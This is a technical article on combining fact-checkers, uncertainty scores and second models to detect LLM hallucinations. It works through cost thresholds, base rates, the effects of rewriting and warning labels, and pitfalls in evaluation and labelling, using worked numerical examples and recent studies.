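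*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested an agent modelled on FIRE that could request a second search, which it did for 25% of the claims in one dataset and 31% in another. Accuracy on the first dataset rose from 38.1% with a single search to 47.6% with the optional second search, but on the second dataset it fell from 60.0% to 56.4%. The samples were small, so these changes represent only six more correct verdicts on the first and two fewer on the second. When people selected the evidence, accuracy was 87.3% on the first and 70.9% on the second, so finding the right evidence mattered far more than the rule for searching again.

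Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a company that sells claim verification, report the most detailed cost figures in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026). They gave 495 claims, each with its evidence, to a cheap commercial verifier called Jev and to GPT-6 Astra. They also tested a cascade that accepts Jev's confident verdicts and sends the rest, about 30% of the claims, to GPT-6 Astra. They count a claim as an error if the evidence does not support it.

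| System | Cost per 1,000 claims | Average accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | $0.05 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| Cascade | $2.92 | 74.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | $8.93 | 73.8% | 14.1% |

The accuracy figures weight supported and unsupported claims equally and hide a large difference in errors. GPT-6 Astra missed fewer unsupported claims than Jev but raised more false alarms, flagging about 27% of the supported claims compared with Jev's 18%. The cascade cut the cost by two thirds but let through more errors than GPT-6 Astra did.

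Choosing claims by Jev's confidence was not clearly better than choosing them at random. When Do Rosario and Atef sent GPT-6 Astra a similar share of the claims at random, the cost was about the same and the accuracy was 73.4%, too close to the other results to tell apart in a sample this small. Jev's probabilities separated supported from unsupported claims well (AUROC 0.87), but they were worse at separating its correct verdicts from its mistakes (AUROC 0.72), which is what a cascade depends on. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's miss rate only when it sent that model about 65% of the claims, at a cost of $6.43.

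### The 1,000-claim example in stages

In the earlier example with 100 false claims and 900 true ones, 80 of the false claims and 180 of the true ones have high uncertainty scores. A staged system therefore sends 260 claims to the checker instead of all 1,000. Suppose the system clears a claim only if the checker finds supporting evidence, and keeps it flagged if the checker refutes it or finds nothing.

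Of the 80 false claims, the checker finds evidence on 56 and wrongly clears about 6. The other 74 stay flagged. Of the 180 true claims, it finds evidence on 126 and clears 122. The remaining 58 are false alarms, 54 of them because the search found nothing. In total, the system misses 26 false claims: the 6 wrongly cleared and 20 confident errors that the checker never examined.

These are the same errors that the both-flag rule makes when the checker flags claims that lack evidence. A claim needs both flags either way, so running the uncertainty score first only reduces the number of claims the checker has to check.

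The fallback rule, which checks every claim first, catches 87 false claims and raises 73 false alarms. Compared with the staged system, it takes 740 more searches, catches 13 more false claims and raises 15 more false alarms. That is about 57 more searches for each additional false claim caught. It needs so many because only 20 of the 740 confident claims are false.

Staging does much worse if confident errors are more common. If the score missed 50 of the 100 false claims instead of 20, the staged system would catch only about 47. The fallback rule would still catch 78, because the checker would refute many of the confident errors.

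A developer might not notice the problem from the system's records. The checker examined 80 false claims and left 74 flagged, an apparent recall of 93%. Recall falls to 74% when the count includes the 20 confident errors, which don't appear in the checker's records.

### Ways to catch confident errors

The table shows what four additions to the staged system would do in the same example. Each keeps the original 260 searches and also checks some of the 740 confident claims. The system flags these added claims only if the evidence refutes them, since a failed search is weak evidence that a confident claim is false.

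| Claims the system searches for | Searches | Errors caught | Errors never searched | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain claims only | 260 | 74 | 20 | 58 |
| Also a random tenth of the confident claims | 334 | 76 | 18 | 59 |
| Also claims above a lower threshold | 531 | 84 | 5 | 63 |
| Also a fifth of the confident claims, chosen by topic | 408 | 81 | 10 | 61 |
| Also confident claims that a second model disputes | 350 | 86 | 2 | 59 |
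| Every claim (fallback rule) | 1,000 | 87 | 0 | 73 |

**Random sampling** catches few errors but lets a developer estimate how many the system misses. A random tenth of the confident claims contains two false ones on average, and about one sample in eight contains none. To estimate an error rate of 2.7% to within one percentage point, a developer needs to check about 1,000 confident claims, collected over many answers. People should review the checker's results, because it makes mistakes too. If it checked all 740 confident claims in this example, it would refute about 28, 15 of which would be true.

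Lowering the threshold sends more claims to the checker. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, reducing the number of errors below the threshold from 20 to 5 means checking 531 claims. This works only if errors score at least slightly higher than facts, so lowering a threshold on semantic entropy won't catch self-consistent errors.

**Routing by topic** helps if confident errors cluster in subjects the developer can identify. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a fifth of the confident claims contain half of the confident errors. Searching for evidence on that fifth catches about six more errors, while searching on a random fifth catches two or three. The developer can use the random sample to find which topics have the most errors, but also needs to know where searching works, since the benefit varies by subject. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in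 which a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims derived from Wikipedia.

A developer can also choose which claims to check by how much harm an error would do. A medical assistant could check every drug dose, however confident the model was, and check the founding dates of hospitals only when the uncertainty score flags them. This may not catch more errors per search than random sampling, but the errors it catches are the ones most likely to hurt someone.

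**A second model** does best in the table, but this result assumes that it repeats only 2 of the 20 confident errors and disputes 10% of the true claims. The first assumption is close to the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found for one pair of models. The second means that the system has to run searches on only 90 more claims. If the second model repeated half of the confident errors, the total caught would fall from 86 to 81.

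This approach also requires 740 calls to the second model, so it saves money only if those calls cost much less than searches. Xue and colleagues found that even fairly small verifiers can help, but they used them on answers with moderate disagreement, where the first model was already somewhat uncertain. To catch confident errors, the second model has to check the answers that their algorithm accepts unchecked.

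## Choosing a rule from error costs and error rates

In the 1,000-claim example, the fallback rule missed 13 false claims and raised 73 false alarms, while the either-flags rule missed 7 and raised 195. To choose between them, a designer has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is false. Passing the claim has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when the first cost is higher, which means

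p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version of this threshold for any choice between two classes.

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For a claim with a 20% chance of being false, passing costs 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average and flagging costs 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the system should flag the claim even though it is probably true. In a similar example from Elkan, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

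In the 1,000-claim example, more than 10% of the claims are false in three groups: the two that the checker refuted (93% and 45% false) and the uncertain claims without evidence (31%). In every other group, at most 4% are false. The fallback rule flags exactly those three groups.

The threshold can differ from claim to claim, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out. For example, if missing an error in a drug dose is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should flag any dose with more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

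The formula needs calibrated probabilities, and *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that scores that only rank cases are not enough. A semantic entropy of 0.3, for example, doesn't mean a 30% chance of error. A designer who has only such a score can try many thresholds on labelled claims and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

### Ranking the rules by cost

The table shows the total cost of five rules in the 1,000-claim example, where one false alarm costs 1. Each column assumes a different cost for a miss, and the lowest total in each column is in bold. "Pass" and "flag" refer to what the checker does with claims that lack evidence.

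| Rule | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 2 | Miss costs 9 | Miss costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-flag (pass) | **53** | 103 | 450 | 1,492 |
| Checker alone (pass) | 56 | **93** | 352 | 1,129 |
| Fallback | 86 | 99 | **190** | 463 |
| Either-flags (pass) | 203 | 210 | 262 | **417** |
| Either-flags (flag) | 413 | 414 | 424 | 453 |

Both-flag causes the least total harm of these rules when a miss is less than about 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. The checker alone is best from about 1.2 to 2.3 times, fallback from about 2.3 to 22 times, and either-flags above that.

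Each switching point depends on the claims that two neighbouring rules treat differently. Moving from the checker alone to fallback also flags the uncertain claims without evidence, of which 24 are false and 54 are true. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than 54 / 24 = 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from fallback to either-flags also flags the uncertain claims that the checker supported. About 5.6 of these are false and 122.2 are true, so the switching point is 122.2 / 5.6, or about 22.

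A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often enough, because fallback is the best rule over a wide range. A designer who thinks a miss is between 5 and 15 times as bad would choose fallback at either end of that estimate. If a miss is more than 36 times as bad, the either-flags rule should also flag every claim without evidence.

These totals leave out searches. The staged system, which checks only uncertain claims, misses about 13 more false claims than fallback but raises 15 fewer false alarms and needs 740 fewer searches. If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, fallback's fewer misses outweigh its extra false alarms by the equivalent of about 98 false alarms, or 0.13 per extra search. The staged system is therefore better overall if a search counts more than about an eighth as much as a false alarm.

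### When false claims are rarer

The example assumes that 10% of claims are false. If only 2% are false and the error rates stay the same, the 1,000 claims include 20 false ones and 980 true ones. Fallback then catches 17 false claims and raises 79 false alarms. Its precision falls from 54% to 18%, although it is no worse at judging true or false claims.

Real checkers also have lower precision when unsupported claims are rarer. The discharge-summary checker that Zeba and colleagues tested had a precision of 57% on data in which a quarter of the claims were unsupported. If only 2% were unsupported, its precision would be about 7% with the same miss and false alarm rates.

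Low rates like these are realistic for some kinds of error. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five recent models for code and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned did not exist.

A lower base rate also changes which rule is best. There are now 49 true claims for each false one instead of 9, so each additional catch brings about 5.4 times as many false alarms as before. The switching points rise by the same factor, from 1.2, 2.3 and 22 to about 6.5, 12 and 119. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the checker alone is now better than fallback.

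Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) express this relationship as a single ratio: the share of false claims times the cost of a miss, divided by the share of true claims times the cost of a false alarm. The best rule stays the same as long as this ratio does.

A combiner trained on data with many errors needs a similar correction, because its estimated probabilities of error will be too high where errors are rare. Elkan shows how to adjust them when only the mix of true and false claims has changed. For the uncertain claims without evidence, this adjustment lowers the probability of being false from 31% to about 8%, below the 10% threshold.

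### What a flag triggers

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with a flagged claim. If it deletes the claim, the reader loses a true statement. That may hardly matter if the statement gives a founding date, but it could be dangerous if it warns about a drug interaction.

A warning label leaves the claim in place, so a false alarm takes some of the reader's attention and reduces their trust somewhat. But labels can make misses more harmful. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which studied a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, describes the "implied truth effect", in which people who see warnings on some content tend to rate the unmarked content as more accurate than it is.

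Readers may also ignore a correct warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) discusses a 400-person experiment with disclaimers and highlighted uncertain words, and concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. A designer who relies on warnings shouldn't count every flagged error as harm prevented.

With human review, every flag takes a reviewer's time, including the correct ones. If a review costs r and a miss costs M, flagging is worthwhile when p > r / M. If a miss costs nine times as much as a review, the threshold is 11% instead of 10%.

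Academic conferences already use this arrangement to check submitted papers for invented references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested detectors on 2,526 bibliography entries. Most of the faulty entries were created for the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the faulty entries and flagged 5% of the valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the faulty entries and flagged 15% of the valid ones.

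If 2% of 10,000 references are faulty, Gemini catches 95 of the 200 and raises 490 false alarms, while Claude catches 181 and raises about 1,510. Gemini's precision is higher, at 16% compared with 11%, but Claude finds 86 more faulty references. That takes about 1,100 more reviews, or about 13 for each additional fault found. A conference might accept that if it has enough people to check the flags. If it doesn't, it has to set the threshold by how many flags they can check, however serious each kind of error is.

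### When a flag triggers a rewrite

Rewriting can turn a false alarm into a new error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* provides unusually detailed data on this. Its pipeline had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims, compared them with passages from European heart-disease guidelines, and labelled each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. The pipeline accepted unverifiable claims and had GPT-5.4 rewrite refuted ones, for up to three rounds. Running it three times with each of four search set-ups produced 1,920 final answers.

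In a manual audit, a single doctor confirmed that 284 of the 606 flagged claims were hallucinations, a precision of 47%. Precision was low mainly because only a small share of all the claims were false. The pipeline accepted 14,274 claims, so it flagged at most about 2.3% of the true claims.

The researchers grouped repeated flags on the same claim and traced what happened to each claim after rewriting.

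| Result of rewriting | Hallucinations | Verifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after three rounds | 6 | 8 |
| Mixed results | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

Rewriting fixed 64% of the hallucinations but made 20% of the wrongly refuted claims false. In Varshney and colleagues' 2023 system, repairs made only 3% of the wrongly flagged sentences false.

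If the only aim is fewer errors, these two rates mean that a rewrite helps when p × 0.64 > (1 − p) × 0.20, that is, when p is above about 24%. The verifier's flags were right 47% of the time, so rewriting every refuted claim still reduced the number of errors. Rewriting every unverifiable claim as well could easily have increased it. Similarly, when *HALMES* (2026) allowed more false alarms from its detector for models that describe images, the detector triggered more interventions and the descriptions contained more hallucinations.

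The cardiology study reports that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors that the verifier was still refuting when rewriting stopped. Rewriting had introduced 17 of these 49 errors.

To look for missed errors, the same doctor reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted as supported, without seeing the verdicts, and found five wrong. After weighting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims, or about 452, were wrong. The share of answers containing an error was therefore probably much higher than 1.7%.

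The study's 3.2% "miss rate" is the share of accepted claims that are false. Of all the false claims, 452 / (452 + 284), or about 61%, were accepted. The study's confidence interval for the 452 runs from 95 to 963, so the true figure could be between 25% and 77%. The doctor's sample also left out unverifiable claims, which may contain more errors.

GPT-5.4 also rechecked the flagged claims and agreed with 234 of the 284 correct flags and 149 of the 322 false alarms. By this estimate, requiring both models to refute a claim would raise precision from 47% to 61%, avoiding 173 false alarms but missing 50 more hallucinations. This is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems unlikely for medical advice unless the rewrites are very harmful.

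GPT-5.4's disagreement was also useful for claims that the verifier had accepted. In the doctor's sample, 3 of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. With a 10% threshold, a designer would send the disputed claims to a human reviewer and pass the rest, but 11 claims are too few to measure their error rate well.

### What an evaluation should report

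A designer needs both error rates at a fixed threshold, and many papers don't report them. Kang and colleagues note that researchers generally prefer measures that don't depend on a threshold, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a recent benchmark of 16 detection methods, uses AUROC as its primary metric. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes an old objection to such measures, that an average over all cost ratios is worthless when one detector has lower costs at low ratios, another has lower costs at high ones, and the designer knows which side of the crossing point applies.

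To compare ways of combining a fact-checker with an uncertainty score, the designer also needs the errors broken down by whether the checker found evidence and how confident the model was. The most useful format is the six-row table from the 1,000-claim example, which lists the number of true and false claims for each combination of verdict and uncertainty. The designer can calculate the errors of every simple rule from those twelve counts, but can't recover the counts from the two detectors' separate error rates.

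The evaluation should also state how it counts claims without a verdict. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger's reference checker caught 82% of faulty references when they counted undecided entries as valid, and 99% when they left those entries out. The false alarm rate was almost the same both ways.

Error rates from one model may not hold for another, or even for the same model later. In *HALLMARK*, the false alarm rate of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September. GPT-5.1's rate was 41% on older papers and 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Rewording the prompt changed false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. A designer should therefore measure error rates on recent questions, using the deployed model and prompt, and repeat the measurement after updates.

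The last number a designer needs is the share of claims that are false in actual use. The share of flagged claims is a poor substitute because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in the terms used here is

share false = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

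In the 2% example, fallback flags 9.7% of claims, and the formula gives (0.097 − 0.081) / (0.87 − 0.081), or 2%. But when errors are rare, the estimate is sensitive to the measured false alarm rate. If the designer had measured that rate as 9% instead of 8.1%, the estimate would fall below 1%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) also warns that a detector with low recall may flag almost nothing even when errors are common.

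### Wrong labels

All of these measurements depend on labels of which claims are false, and those labels also contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that at least 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After the labels were corrected and the ambiguous items removed, "not attributable" items fell from 869 to 693, while "attributable" items rose from 872 to 897. The specialised checker MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth among nine models.

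Automatic labels can be much worse. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human labels on 900 short answers, 499 of them correct. When GPT-5.4 was asked whether a reference answer supported each response, it labelled 381 of the correct answers as hallucinations, often because they added true details that the reference lacked. When it was asked about factual correctness instead, it mislabelled 76. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the prompt, mislabelling 84 correct answers with the first and 54 with the second.

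Even a small rate of such mistakes matters when false claims are rare. In the 2% example, suppose the labels mark 5% of the true claims as false. That adds 49 claims to the 20 that are false, so most of the claims labeled as hallucinations are true. The effect on fallback's measured errors depends on which claims are mislabeled.

| Labels | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
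| All correct | 8.1% | 13% | 18% |
| 49 wrong, unrelated to the flags | 8.1% | 69% | 22% |
| 49 wrong, all on flagged claims | 3.3% | 4% | 69% |

If the label errors are unrelated to the detector's flags, the false alarm rate stays the same, but fallback seems to miss most errors because it correctly passes true claims that the labels call false. If all the wrong labels fall on claims that fallback also flags, 49 of its 79 false alarms count as catches, which makes it look far better than it is. The overlap would rarely be complete, but some is likely when the labels and the detector both treat unsupported claims as false.

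When labels mark false claims as true, correct flags on those claims count as false alarms. With so few false claims, this hardly affects fallback, but it can matter for a stricter rule. In the 2% example, the both-flag rule with the "pass" policy would catch 10 false claims and raise 4 false alarms. If the labels marked 2 of those 10 claims as true, the rule would seem to raise 6 false alarms.

Valjakka and colleagues recommend testing automatic labels against a small set of human ones before using them. When errors are rare, people should also check the flagged claims, because this measures precision directly. Measuring misses takes much more work. In the 2% example, fallback passes about 903 claims, of which only 2.6 are false, so finding ten misses by random sampling would take about 3,500 checks. At four minutes each, the average in Seo and colleagues' study, that is more than 230 hours.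 The evaluator can reduce this time by checking a larger share of the claims that a second model disputes, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.
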